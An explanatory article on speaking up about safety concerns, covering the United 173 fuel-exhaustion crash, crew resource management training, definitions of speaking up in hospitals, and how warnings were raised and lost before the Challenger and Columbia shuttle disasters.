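# Speaking up about safety concerns in hospitals, aviation and engineering

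## What speaking up about safety means

Speaking up about safety means telling a colleague, usually a more senior one, that something at work looks dangerous. For example, a nurse might warn a surgeon who is about to operate on the wrong side, or an engineer might report that a part keeps cracking in tests. Psychologists, clinicians and accident investigators have studied for decades why people speak up or hold back, how the listener reacts, and whether training makes a difference. Much of that work stems from a December 1978 accident in which an airliner ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon.

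### United Airlines Flight 173

Flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people on board, was flying from New York to Portland by way of Denver. When the crew lowered the landing gear, they felt a thump, the aircraft yawed to the right, and only the nose wheel showed a green light. The captain asked air traffic control for time and began to circle at 5,000 feet. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the aircraft started circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, which gave it roughly an hour.

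The crew spent most of the hour on the landing gear and on preparing the cabin for a rough landing. At about 17:40 the captain radioed the airline's maintenance staff that he had 7,000 pounds of fuel left and would hold for another 15 or 20 minutes. Shortly before 17:47 the first officer asked the flight engineer how much fuel they had, and he said 5,000 pounds. Two minutes later the first officer asked the captain and got the same figure. Nobody said that 5,000 pounds would last about 23 minutes at the rate they were burning it.

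Just after 17:50 the captain asked for landing figures that assumed another fifteen minutes in the air, with three or four thousand pounds of fuel left. Fifteen minutes would have left about 1,700. The flight engineer objected: "Not enough. Fifteen minutes is gonna – really run us low on fuel here." He then entered three thousand pounds on the landing card anyway, and the captain had him tell the company to expect four thousand. At 18:02, when the aircraft was about five nautical miles from the airport, the flight engineer reported "about three on the fuel and that's it". The captain answered with an instruction about the boost pumps, in case the gear folded on touchdown, and they kept flying away from the runway. Four minutes later, some 17 miles out, the first engine began to fail. The first officer said they were going to lose an engine, and when the captain twice asked why, he answered,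 "Fuel." The aircraft crashed in a Portland suburb at about 18:15, killing eight passengers, the flight engineer and a flight attendant.

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) define three terms in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*. Safety voice is telling someone of equal or higher rank about a perceived danger in order to prevent harm. Safety silence is having such a concern and not voicing it. Safety listening is how the person told of the danger responds, from acting on the warning to dismissing it.

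The flight engineer's "Not enough" was safety voice, and the captain, who kept to his plan, listened badly. The crew's other failures are harder to classify. The NTSB put the probable cause on the captain, who neither monitored the fuel nor responded properly to what his crew told him about it. It named as a contributing factor that the other two had failed "either to fully comprehend the criticality of the fuel state" or to get their concern across to him. The distinction matters because someone who hasn't worked out how many minutes the fuel will last has no concern to withhold. According to *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, a later account of the crash by the Federal Aviation Administration, the recorded talk made it clear that at least the captain and the flight engineer were surprised when the engines stopped. So the crew knew the fuel was low, but probably did not all know how little time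 that left them. Noort's thesis, *The Behavioural Nature of Safety Voice* (2020), presents a model in which having a concern, voicing it and listening to it all contribute to preventing harm. On Flight 173, all three failed at some point in the hour.

United's flight operations manual of June 1978 already required crew members who noticed a departure from safe practices to advise the captain immediately.

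### Dangers of minutes and dangers of years

The low fuel was an in-the-moment concern, a warning about a danger that will do harm within seconds to hours. These concerns come up constantly in hospitals. Noort and colleagues cite the death of Elaine Bromiley, a patient with a difficult airway, meaning that her team struggled to get oxygen into her. Those in charge dismissed the concerns of others in the room. A patient without oxygen has only minutes to live, so a warning of this kind has to reach one particular person in a few words while that person is busy with something else.

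Flight 173 also carried a danger of the other sort, which had been known for eleven years. The thump came from the right main landing gear, where a cylinder that should have slowed the wheels' fall pulled apart at the threads of a corroded fitting. According to the NTSB, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, wrote to every DC-8 operator in July 1967 that several of these fittings had fractured at the roots of the threads. It advised sealing the threads against corrosion, and in 1968 it issued a bulletin on replacing the rod ends with a stronger type. United began inspecting the cylinders with gamma rays in 1973 and last checked the ones on this aircraft in April 1977. Its maintenance instructions also provided for modifying cylinders that showed corrosion damage, but nobody had modified this one.

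Long-running concerns are warnings about dangers that persist for weeks to years. The speaker has time to write the warning down, gather data and go to somebody else if the first person doesn't act. But the warning is harder to press while nothing bad happens. United did respond to the manufacturer with inspections, but a problem that can wait until the next inspection competes with everything else that needs doing. Repeated delays can lead to normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed it yet. For example, a mechanic who has seen corroded threads on dozens of cylinders, all of which held, may stop seeing corrosion as a warning sign.

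Rank affects both kinds of concern. Power distance is the degree to which people in a group accept unequal power as normal. Where it is high, a junior pilot may find it natural for the captain to decide and improper to press a point. Captain Malburn McBroom had 27,638 flight hours and his first officer had 5,209, and the FAA thought this gap may have made the rest of the crew more willing to rely on him and slower to question him. The NTSB wrote that a captain's stature and management style can put "subtle pressure" on a crew to think as he does. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can speak openly without being punished or humiliated. It is a property of the team, and can be high or low whether a given member is bold or timid.

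### Crew resource management

The Portland crash fitted a pattern that investigators had been seeing all decade. In December 1972 an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 descended into the Florida Everglades while its crew worked on a landing gear light, killing 101 people. In March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on the runway at Tenerife, still the deadliest accident in aviation. Cooper, White and Lauber reviewed jet transport accidents worldwide between 1968 and 1976 and found more than 60 in which breakdowns in crew coordination played a significant part. Airliners carry two or three pilots so that one can catch another's mistake, but in these accidents that safeguard failed.

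NASA presented the research at a 1979 workshop called Resource Management on the Flightdeck. Helmreich, a psychologist at the University of Texas, argued in a paper for NASA that personality and situation together determine how crews respond, and that the way to study this was to watch a full crew fly a full mission. The same year, the NTSB recommended that airlines teach captains the merits of participative management and make assertiveness training a standard part of the curriculum for cockpit and cabin crews. United ran the first course in 1981, other airlines followed, and the FAA later made the training compulsory.

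Crew resource management, or CRM, is training that teaches flight crews to share information, challenge errors and use everyone's knowledge. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* says first officers "are no longer expected to keep silent" and captains are expected to ask for their views. According to *Crew Resource Management Critical Essays*, participants in United's original seminar role-played situations from ordinary flying and then told one another how they had come across. The stated aim was "synergism in the cockpit". *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) traces how the content changed, and Psych Safety's summary under the same title gives some of the reasons. The first courses borrowed psychological tests and games from corporate management training, and pilots called them charm school. After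 a second NASA workshop in 1986, the "C" changed from "cockpit" to "crew" and the material moved closer to flying, though "synergy" still attracted particular scorn.

The version that Helmreich and colleagues favoured assumes that people will make errors, and teaches crews habits for avoiding them, trapping those that still occur and limiting the damage from the rest. This gives a sceptical pilot a better reason than harmony to welcome a challenge, since a first officer who says the altitude is wrong has trapped an error and need not be questioning the captain's authority.

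Many courses also teach graded assertiveness, a sequence of increasingly direct challenges. The best-known version in hospitals is CUS, for "concerned", "uncomfortable" and "safety issue". Using CUS, the first officer on Flight 173 might have said "I'm concerned about the fuel", then "I'm uncomfortable with another fifteen minutes", and finally "This is a safety issue, we have to land now". The NTSB criticized him for making several subtle comments about fuel and giving no direct view until an engine had flamed out.

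Hospitals adopted the courses and scripts from aviation. The main American programme, TeamSTEPPS, was developed by the Department of Defense and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in the 2000s. It teaches clinical teams leadership, communication, mutual support and monitoring of the situation. The methods do not transfer exactly, because a cockpit crew is two or three people of one profession looking at the same instruments, while an operating theatre mixes surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses who trained separately, answer to different superiors and may have met that morning.

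### An unsettled definition

Hospital staff are often told to speak up, but the research literature is vague about what that involves. In *Defining Speaking Up in the Healthcare System*, Kane, Munn and colleagues (2023) searched four databases for work published between 1999 and 2020. They found 294 articles that mentioned speaking up for patient safety or a synonym for it, but only 58 focused on the subject and only 43 defined it. The reviewers defined speaking up as a healthcare professional identifying a concern that might affect patient safety and raising it with someone who has the power to address it.

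Kane and colleagues' definition sounds close to Noort and colleagues' definition of safety voice, but the two differ in ordinary cases. If a junior nurse tells another junior nurse that the swab count looks wrong, her warning meets Noort and colleagues' definition, which includes warnings to equals. It does not meet Kane and colleagues' definition, because she has told nobody who can stop the operation. Neither definition requires wrongdoing, unlike whistleblowing, in which a present or former member of an organisation discloses wrongdoing there to someone who may be able to act.

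A definition of speaking up also has to settle how explicit the words must be. The first officer of Flight 173 asked about fuel three times before any engine failed. If a question can count as a warning, he spoke up early and repeatedly, and the main problem was how the captain listened, but if only a stated view counts, he didn't speak up until it was too late. Researchers who code transcripts have to choose a rule before they start counting, and their totals depend on it.

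Listening has the same problem. *Safety listening in organizations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) collected 36 terms and definitions for it, most of them about the listener's motives. The paper attributes this to the use of surveys and interviews, which capture whether people feel heard but seldom what the listener then did. It defines safety listening by behaviour, as a response to safety voice in order to prevent harm. This definition is easier to apply to the exchange at 18:02, because the captain's reply about boost pumps is on the tape, while nobody can know whether he meant to take in "about three on the fuel".

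*'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'* (Guraya, Ennab and colleagues, 2026) raises a more radical doubt. It draws on interviews with 17 clinicians in Dubai's public health system between April and July 2025. The clinicians understood speaking up in four overlapping ways: showing loyalty to colleagues or the institution, doing what is right, following the proper professional route, and staying true to oneself. These views lead to different conduct. One junior doctor, troubled by something during a night shift, waited until morning to raise it with the colleague in person, and presented the delay as restraint. Waiting may be good judgement when the concern is a long-running one, but if it were about a drug being given to a patient at that moment, waiting would have the same effect as saying nothing.

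Guraya and colleagues call speaking up a "chameleon concept" and think it may be better understood as a judgement made in a particular situation than as a behaviour to be taught. They also doubt that psychological safety explains as much as its advocates suppose, because some interviewees, especially Emirati staff, said they raised concerns out of a duty to look after the system, whether or not they felt safe. The study interviewed seventeen volunteers from one health system, which is enough to show that these meanings exist but not how common each one is, and what people say in interviews may differ from what they do at work. Still, the findings offer a plausible reason why training that treats speaking up as one skill might disappoint, as several reviews of such training suggest it does.

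### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on who speaks up, who listens and what follows comes from several kinds of study. Inquiries into disasters can trace a long-running concern through years of memos and meetings to the point where it stopped. Cockpit recordings preserve what a crew said in its last minutes and how the others answered, without relying on anyone's memory. Both usually cover only cases that ended in disaster, so they don't show how often people behaved the same way and no accident followed. Experiments in which a superior deliberately makes a mistake in front of a junior can show what makes an objection more or less likely. Surveys and interviews collect people's own accounts of staying silent, which recordings miss. Training trials can show whether a course changes what staff do afterwards, and occasionally whether fewer people come to harm. Records from confidential reporting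 systems show which dangers people will disclose to someone other than their boss.

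## The Challenger and Columbia inquiries

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in its right-hand booster rocket. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the booster motors, had advised NASA not to launch because the rubber seals in those joints might fail in the cold. A presidential commission under William Rogers, a former Secretary of State, took sworn testimony from the people who gave that advice and those who rejected it, much of it within a month of the accident. Their testimony gives an unusually full account of how a long-running concern became an in-the-moment one in a single afternoon.

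### Years of damaged seals

Thiokol made each motor in segments and shipped them by rail to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where contractors connected them at field joints. Two rubber O-rings, each a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every field joint. At ignition, gas pressure would push the primary ring across its groove and into the gap, sealing the joint. The secondary ring was the backup, and a layer of putty kept the flame off both.

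In a 1977 pressure test, the two halves of the joint bent apart instead of squeezing together, and both rings leaked. Dunar and Waring (1999) describe what followed in *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, the Alabama center that supervised Thiokol's work. Two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, wrote in January 1978 that the joint needed a redesign to prevent hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". Thiokol disagreed, ground firings of whole motors produced no leaks, and Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol. Miller said later that when you raise a concern and nothing happens, you don't try to back people into a corner.

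Engineers found a scorched primary O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. A year later NASA reclassified the booster joint as having no dependable backup, although most of those working on it still believed that it usually had one. In February 1984 a flight came back with a fifth of an O-ring's thickness gone at one spot. Marshall's review board calculated that the next flight could lose at most 0.090 inch, which was 0.005 inch less than the loss at which a ring had held pressure in the laboratory. The board accepted "some O-ring erosion", and the next flight went ahead.

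The damage in 1985 was worse. Flight 51-C launched that January with its O-rings at about 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest launch so far. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's leading experts on the seals, inspected the recovered boosters. In two joints, gas had blown past the primary ring and turned the grease behind it jet black, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Thiokol told Marshall in February that cold shrank and hardened the rings and could make such damage more likely. But it also called the joint acceptable for flight, described the weather as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, and did not ask for a temperature limit. Boisjoly, who later fought the Challenger launch, had helped make the case for flying after 51-C. In testimony printed in the Rogers Commission's *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), he said he doubted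 that Thiokol could have persuaded NASA to keep flying if he hadn't seen those joints himself.

Then, on flight 51-B in April, the primary ring in a joint next to the nozzle never sealed, and gas started to eat into the secondary ring. Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until a problem is fixed or shown to be safe. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived it for each of the next six flights.

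On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering. He warned that if a field joint behaved as the nozzle joint had, it would be a "jump ball" whether it held, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order – loss of human life". He asked for a full-time team with first priority. According to Dunar and Waring, the resulting task force had five full-time engineers in a company of 2,500 people. In October its manager, Robert Ebeling, opened a report with the word "HELP!" The engineers had requested tests in September of how quickly cold rings spring back, but these had still not taken place in January.

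Boisjoly could hardly have put his concern better. He wrote it down, sent it to the right vice president, named the consequence, asked for something specific and had his manager countersign. But no Marshall official saw the task force's memos, and NASA headquarters heard a milder version in a briefing on 19 August. At that briefing, Thiokol and Marshall rated the field joint their "highest concern" but concluded that flying was safe if crews assembled and leak-checked the joints with care. Marshall had apparently told Thiokol to cut a sentence saying that low temperatures made the problem worse. In December Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director for the motor, asked Marshall to end the monthly problem reports because the task force was working on the problem. Marshall's tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger flew.

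### The night of 27 January 1986

NASA was the first to ask about the cold. After high crosswinds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, Marshall's motor manager asked Thiokol whether anyone was worried about the forecast for the next morning. Ebeling gathered the engineers in Utah. The forecast was 18 degrees overnight and about 26 at launch time, far below anything they had flown. Ebeling phoned McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, who told him that this should be an engineering decision and the engineers should name the lowest acceptable temperature. McDonald then asked Marshall's office at Kennedy to set up a conference call.

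After a short preliminary call at 5:45 pm, Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of shuttle projects at Marshall, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was raising questions. Lovingood urged Reinartz to bring in Marshall's director, William Lucas, and to alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Reinartz described the concern to Lucas in a motel room but did not tell Aldrich. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), he confirmed that this was his own decision.

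The main call began at 8:45. The engineers had faxed over charts, several of them handwritten that afternoon. Boisjoly argued that cold makes the ring harder and its grease thicker, so the ring takes longer to cross the groove while the joint is opening. For the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, the secondary ring would probably catch any gas that got past the primary. Between 0.17 and 0.33 seconds that became less likely, and after that there might be no backup. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, but he knew that the cold was "away from goodness". Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch below 53 degrees, the temperature of 51-C.

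Reinartz said he understood that the motors were qualified from 40 to 90 degrees. Mulloy objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint and should not write one on the eve of a launch. McDonald, in the same room in Florida, heard Mulloy ask when they would ever fly. Newspapers reported this as "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy said he might have used some of those words but doubted that they went out over the line. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Somebody also pointed out that soot had got past the rings on a launch at 75 degrees. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, said he couldn't recommend launching over his engineers' objection, then asked for five minutes off the line.

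Just before the line went quiet for the caucus, McDonald said that the routine leak check pushes the primary ring to the wrong side of its groove and the secondary ring to the right side. He meant that cold would hurt the primary ring more, and he later called it "a good news-bad news comment", but Hardy took the remark as an argument for launching. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior vice president in Utah, testified that McDonald's remark had prompted the caucus more than NASA's displeasure had.

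The discussion was meant to take five minutes but lasted thirty. Mason said that management would have to decide. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor casings, walked up the table and sketched the joint on a pad. Boisjoly laid out photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading anyone, and by Boisjoly's account no other engineer spoke. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four vice presidents then agreed that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would hold if the primary ring failed.

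At about 11 pm Kilminster read out this reasoning and recommended launch. Reinartz asked whether anybody disagreed. Boisjoly said nothing, and later told the commission that he had had his say and that managers had the right to decide. Ben Powers, a motor engineer at Marshall, also stayed silent, although he had told his own superior that he supported Thiokol "100 percent" and that it was too cold to launch.

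McDonald kept objecting. When Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, McDonald refused to sign it, so Kilminster did. McDonald told Mulloy and Reinartz that he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the motor's qualified range. He said he would cancel the launch because of the O-rings, the ice on the pad, and seas so rough that the booster recovery ships were heading for shore. They answered that these weren't his problems but that they would pass them on. At about 11:30 they telephoned Aldrich and discussed the ships and the ice. McDonald walked in partway through the call with the signed fax and assumed that they had already covered the O-rings.

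### Who had heard the warning

By launch time the senior NASA officials knew very different things.

| Official | Position | Knowledge of Thiokol's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy, Reinartz, Hardy | Marshall managers on the call | Heard it in full, then heard Thiokol withdraw it |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall | Heard of a concern at 7 pm, and at 5 am that it was resolved |
| Arnold Aldrich | Shuttle programme manager, Houston | None; discussed ships and ice |
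| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight, NASA headquarters | None |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | None |
| Richard Smith | Director of the Kennedy Space Center | None |

Mulloy and Hardy heard the warning and argued against it. They listened poorly, in the sense that Noort and colleagues give to safety listening, but they gave reasons, and the engineers knew they had lost the argument. The warning never reached Aldrich and Moore, who could only take the absence of bad news as good news. McDonald had no doubt that his concerns had gone up to them, because that was how reviews worked, so he had no reason to go to them himself. When a warning is not passed on, the person who gave it can believe that someone senior has considered and rejected it.

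Information also failed to travel in the other direction. Mulloy testified that he did not know what happened in the Thiokol caucus. Lucas said he would certainly have objected had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Reinartz's closing question could have revealed their opposition, but an engineer in Utah would have had to contradict four of his own vice presidents in front of their customer to voice it. On the morning of the launch, an inspection crew measured about 8 degrees near the lower part of the right booster but didn't report it because NASA had no launch limit for surface temperature.

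### Did poor communication cause the launch?

The Rogers Commission blamed the decision process. It concluded that Marshall's managers tended to contain problems instead of passing them up, and that Thiokol reversed its position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". The commission thought the people in charge would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

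Thomas, the launch director, supported this when he testified that he would have waited for 53 degrees. But he said so after the accident, when it would have been hard for any official to say otherwise. Reinartz doubted that telling Aldrich would have stopped the launch, because by then Thiokol and Marshall agreed. Headquarters also already knew about the erosion. The commission judged that the August briefing on it was detailed enough to require action before the next flight, but headquarters let the flights continue. Still, a briefing about erosion is a weaker warning than the news that the contractor's engineers oppose the next day's launch, and nobody above Marshall received that news before the launch.

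The commission's claim that Thiokol acted to please its customer rests on circumstantial evidence. NASA was inviting rival firms to compete for part of Thiokol's business and was negotiating with the company that same month. The contract also rewarded speed. Dunar and Waring quote a calculation that fees for cost savings and punctual delivery could reach 14 per cent of the contract's value, and the fee for safety 1 per cent. Mason denied that the caucus had discussed the schedule and said that nobody had telephoned to press for a launch. Thiokol had a motive to please NASA, but the testimony doesn't establish that this motive was decisive.

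Dunar and Waring think the commission oversimplified. In their view, it dismissed what the Marshall people said and relied on hindsight, picking out the alarming memos and passing over years of reassuring tests. They argue that the managers had studied the joint, believed it was safe and reported what they believed. The managers stayed silent because they were confident, not to cover anything up.

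Dunar and Waring seem right that Mulloy and Hardy did not expect a disaster. The two managers had fourteen charts to consider and a record of many successful firings, and I know of nothing in the testimony to suggest that they privately expected one. But Dunar and Waring also say that the managers could not have prevented the accident. Hardy had already promised not to launch over Thiokol's objection, so Challenger would have stayed on the pad if he and Mulloy had simply accepted the company's first recommendation against launching. The same chapter also shows that a sincere belief can rest on poor work, since no one at Marshall or Thiokol had compared ring damage with temperature across all the flights. Mulloy himself said two years later that if there had been a fatal error, it was accepting the damage on 51-B.

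### How damage became normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how competent people came to hold that belief, and introduced the term "normalization of deviance". In her account, engineers found an unexpected kind of damage, analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and flew again. When the shuttle came back safely, that level of damage became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan argued that nobody broke the rules and no single step looked reckless, so NASA's managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

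The O-ring history follows this pattern closely. The standard originally allowed no erosion. In 1984 it began to allow erosion of less than 0.095 inch, and by late 1985 Mulloy was telling headquarters that leaks past the primary ring were "within previously accepted experience". He later explained that erosion was no longer an anomaly because everyone expected it. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger is no evidence about the next.

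Vaughan's account also explains why the engineers had such trouble that night. They had helped build the standard they now wanted to set aside. NASA's engineers expected numbers, but Boisjoly had a comparison of soot colours and a feeling about where the trend was heading. The questioning was probably routine for Frank Adams, Mulloy's deputy, who thought it was the same as he had sat through thousands of times.

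Her theory is weaker at explaining individual choices. Habit may explain why Mulloy found the argument weak, but Lovingood worked in the same place under the same habits and wanted Aldrich to know. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, told investigators that "we had always done it before". He attributed the failure to tell Aldrich partly to rivalry between Marshall and the Johnson Space Center in Houston, where Aldrich worked.

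### The 75-degree flight and the missing graph

Flight 61-A, in October 1985, was the most awkward evidence for Thiokol's engineers. It launched at 75 degrees, and gas still blew past the primary ring in two field joints. Marshall's managers argued that if seals leaked on a warm day, temperature wasn't the cause. Mason also gave the soot little weight, because he thought erosion mattered more and erosion had happened at many temperatures.

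Boisjoly replied that the two flights weren't alike. The soot on 61-A was grey and splotchy over an arc of about 40 degrees, whereas on 51-C it was black as coal over as much as 110 degrees. He had not seen the 61-A joints and relied on photographs and a younger colleague's description. Joseph Sutter, an aircraft designer on the commission, suggested a better reply to Mason a month after the launch. Blow-by on a warm day, when everything should work well, could mean that the seal was already marginal and that cold might make it fail.

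Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had the evidence to win the argument but presented it badly. Their charts covered a few flights at a time and never compared damage with temperature across all of them. Dunar and Waring make the same criticism and give the figures. Of 24 earlier flights, 20 launched at 66 degrees or above, and three of those had damaged field-joint rings. All four of the colder flights had damage. There are 10,626 ways to pick four flights from 24 and 35 ways to pick four from the seven damaged ones, so if temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all have damage is about 1 in 300. Anyone calculating this now already knows where to draw the line between warm and cold, so the true odds are somewhat less striking. But the pattern was there, and 61-A on its own didn't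 contradict it.

Boisjoly answered Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), a paper with Wade Robison and two other colleagues. They objected that on that night the engineers didn't have all the temperatures on Tufte's graph, and that he had mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures. They also thought he had plotted the wrong thing, because his index of damage counted erosion and the engineers were worried about blow-by, which showed that a ring had sealed late.

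The engineers have the stronger argument about what they could have drawn in an afternoon. Tufte's criticism is fairer when applied to the year before, when Thiokol and Marshall both had time to gather the temperatures and neither did. Even a perfect graph would have had no points below 53 degrees, and the forecast was 26. The most direct evidence about colder rings came from a bench test in which Thiokol squeezed a piece of O-ring, released it and timed how long it took to touch the metal again. At 100 degrees it never lost contact, at 75 it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped. The engineers described this test on the call, but Mulloy preferred two tests with cold gas in which a ring at 30 degrees had sealed, though these used a test device and not a real joint.

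### Who had to prove what

Thiokol's engineers said the usual burden of proof was reversed that evening. McDonald testified that before every earlier flight he had stood up at Marshall and justified each defect, down to a loss of vacuum while a nozzle part was curing, and that the reviewers had hassled him about it, as he thought they should. This time, he said, "we had to prove it wasn't" ready. Lund explained his change of mind in much the same way. He said he had ended up looking for proof that the motor would fail, had found none, and had realised only days later that the roles had switched.

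When evidence is thin, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. Before Challenger, no shuttle had launched below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. That lack of data is a reason to wait if the contractor must show that a launch is safe, but a reason to go ahead if the contractor must show that it is unsafe. Companies deciding whether to release an AI model face a similar choice between requiring evidence that it is safe and requiring evidence that it is unsafe.

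Boisjoly also could not have proved, even in principle, that the cold would make the seals fail. Feynman pointed out to him that five of the six joints on Challenger had held, so that prediction would have been wrong about those five. Boisjoly only had reason to think that the risk had gone up by an unknown amount.

Marshall's managers denied that they had reversed the burden of proof. They said they had flown on the same rationale since 1981, and that a contractor who wanted to overturn it the night before a launch should expect hard questions. They had a point about Thiokol, which could have asked for a temperature limit after mission 51-C but did not. The two sides disagreed about what NASA had already approved. Mulloy thought the joint had been cleared and that cold was a new objection, while the engineers thought NASA had cleared it only for conditions in which it had already flown.

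McDonald could see why NASA might dispute the 53-degree limit, but he asked how it could accept a launch at 26 degrees when the motor was qualified only down to 40. Mulloy answered that 40 referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which would be about 55. McDonald thought this ridiculous, because that much propellant would barely cool in several hours at 100 below zero, while the seals would freeze.

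Waiting for warmer weather would have meant only a short delay that week. Houston mentioned on the call that mornings would probably be back in the fifties by Thursday, two days later. Mulloy was worried about how a 53-degree rule would affect every future winter launch, and he let that worry influence a decision about one morning.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost another shuttle after engineers had raised a concern. Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later a suitcase-sized piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, after sixteen days in orbit, hot gas entered the wing through the hole the foam had made, and Columbia broke up over Texas, killing all seven people on board.

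The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published the first volume of its *Report* in August 2003, found that foam had come off the tank on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights for which it had pictures. NASA's original design requirements allowed no debris to hit the shuttle. As shuttles kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the strikes as a repair job for the ground crew, much as it had come to expect erosion of the O-rings before the Challenger accident. The board, which Vaughan advised, drew this parallel itself.

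Camera analysts noticed the strike the day after launch but could not see where the debris had hit or what damage it had done. NASA set up a Debris Assessment Team of engineers from the agency and its contractors. Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer at the Johnson Space Center, was one of its leaders. The team wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing with its satellites or telescopes. The board found three requests for such pictures. Rocha made one on 21 January in an e-mail to a manager in his own engineering department, asking "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

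The Mission Management Team, the senior managers who ran the flight, never discussed his request as the considered view of the engineers studying the strike. Its chair, Linda Ham, heard on 22 January that somebody had approached the Defense Department. She asked around for anyone with a requirement for pictures, but did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. She found no one and had the approach called off. The day before, she had told a meeting that there was not much they could do about foam damage during the flight. If that was true, pictures had little value and there was little reason to find out who wanted them.

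When Rocha learned that management had declined, he wrote a much stronger e-mail. He called the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", warned of "potentially grave hazards", and cited the NASA posters that told staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told the board that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command and that, having raised the matter once, he would defer to management. Powers had given almost the same reason for staying silent in 1986.

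Without pictures, the engineers relied on a computer program called Crater, which predicted that the foam would have gone right through the heat-resistant tiles. The team discounted the result because Crater usually exaggerated damage. But engineers had calibrated it on tiny fragments, and the contractor's own slide listed the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. Those figures were near the bottom of a slide whose title referred to "conservatism". Tufte criticised the slide in his analysis for the board, and his criticism is stronger here than it is for Challenger, because the key number was on the page but the layout made it easy to miss. On 24 January a manager told Ham's team in a few sentences that the analysis showed no threat to the flight, and left out the uncertainties.

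The board saw the same reversal of the burden of proof as in 1986. The engineers needed pictures to show how bad the damage was, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures. Boisjoly had argued with the people who could stop the launch and heard their reply, but Rocha got an answer relayed from managers who hadn't heard his reasons. Those managers could later say truthfully that no engineer had come to them with a safety objection. The board gave this little weight, noting that the managers had not heard objections partly because they had not asked for them. NASA has since written formal procedures for dissent.

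The case was less hopeless than Ham supposed. The board asked NASA to work out what it might have done if it had known about the hole early. NASA concluded that a hurried launch of the shuttle Atlantis could perhaps have reached the crew before their air ran out, at considerable risk to the rescuers.

### What the inquiries cannot show

An investigator who knows that a seal failed can search thousands of documents for the ones about seals. The managers of 1985 had those documents mixed in with many others about parts that held, which is the only reason the others now look unimportant. The witnesses also had hindsight when they testified after the accident, and they had reputations and perhaps lawsuits to think about. They disagree about who said what on a call that nobody recorded.

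The deeper difficulty is that inquiries begin only after a disaster, so the cases they examine are selected by outcome. Boisjoly wrote his memo in July 1985, and five shuttles flew and returned safely between then and Challenger. Ray and Miller warned of catastrophic failure in 1978, before 24 successful flights, and Miller used the same words again in February 1984. To a manager at Marshall, these were people who had repeatedly predicted a disaster that did not happen. They were right about the design throughout, since each flight ran the risk they described, but he could not have known that from the results alone.

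Neither board counted how often engineers had objected before flights that went well. The Rogers Commission came closest when it asked Mason whether he could recall an earlier time when Thiokol had advised against a launch and NASA had wanted to go ahead. He could not. If he was right, hard questioning was routine but a contractor's recommendation not to launch was rare, and its rarity was a reason to take it seriously. However, one manager's memory of one contractor is weak evidence. Vaughan went further than most, because she followed the O-ring decisions flight by flight from the 1970s instead of starting from the night before the launch. But she too chose this joint because it failed. A study of the shuttle's main engines, which also gave trouble for years but did not destroy an orbiter, might find memos just as alarming.

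At least one known case ended well. In December 1988, debris damaged the heat-shield tiles of Atlantis during launch, and the crew inspected them with a camera on the robot arm. The commander, Robert Gibson, has said in interviews that he thought they might die and that he told mission control how bad the damage looked. Controllers had only poor pictures and decided the damage was not serious. Atlantis landed with more than 700 marks on its heat shield and one tile missing, and the incident was little known until the Columbia accident.

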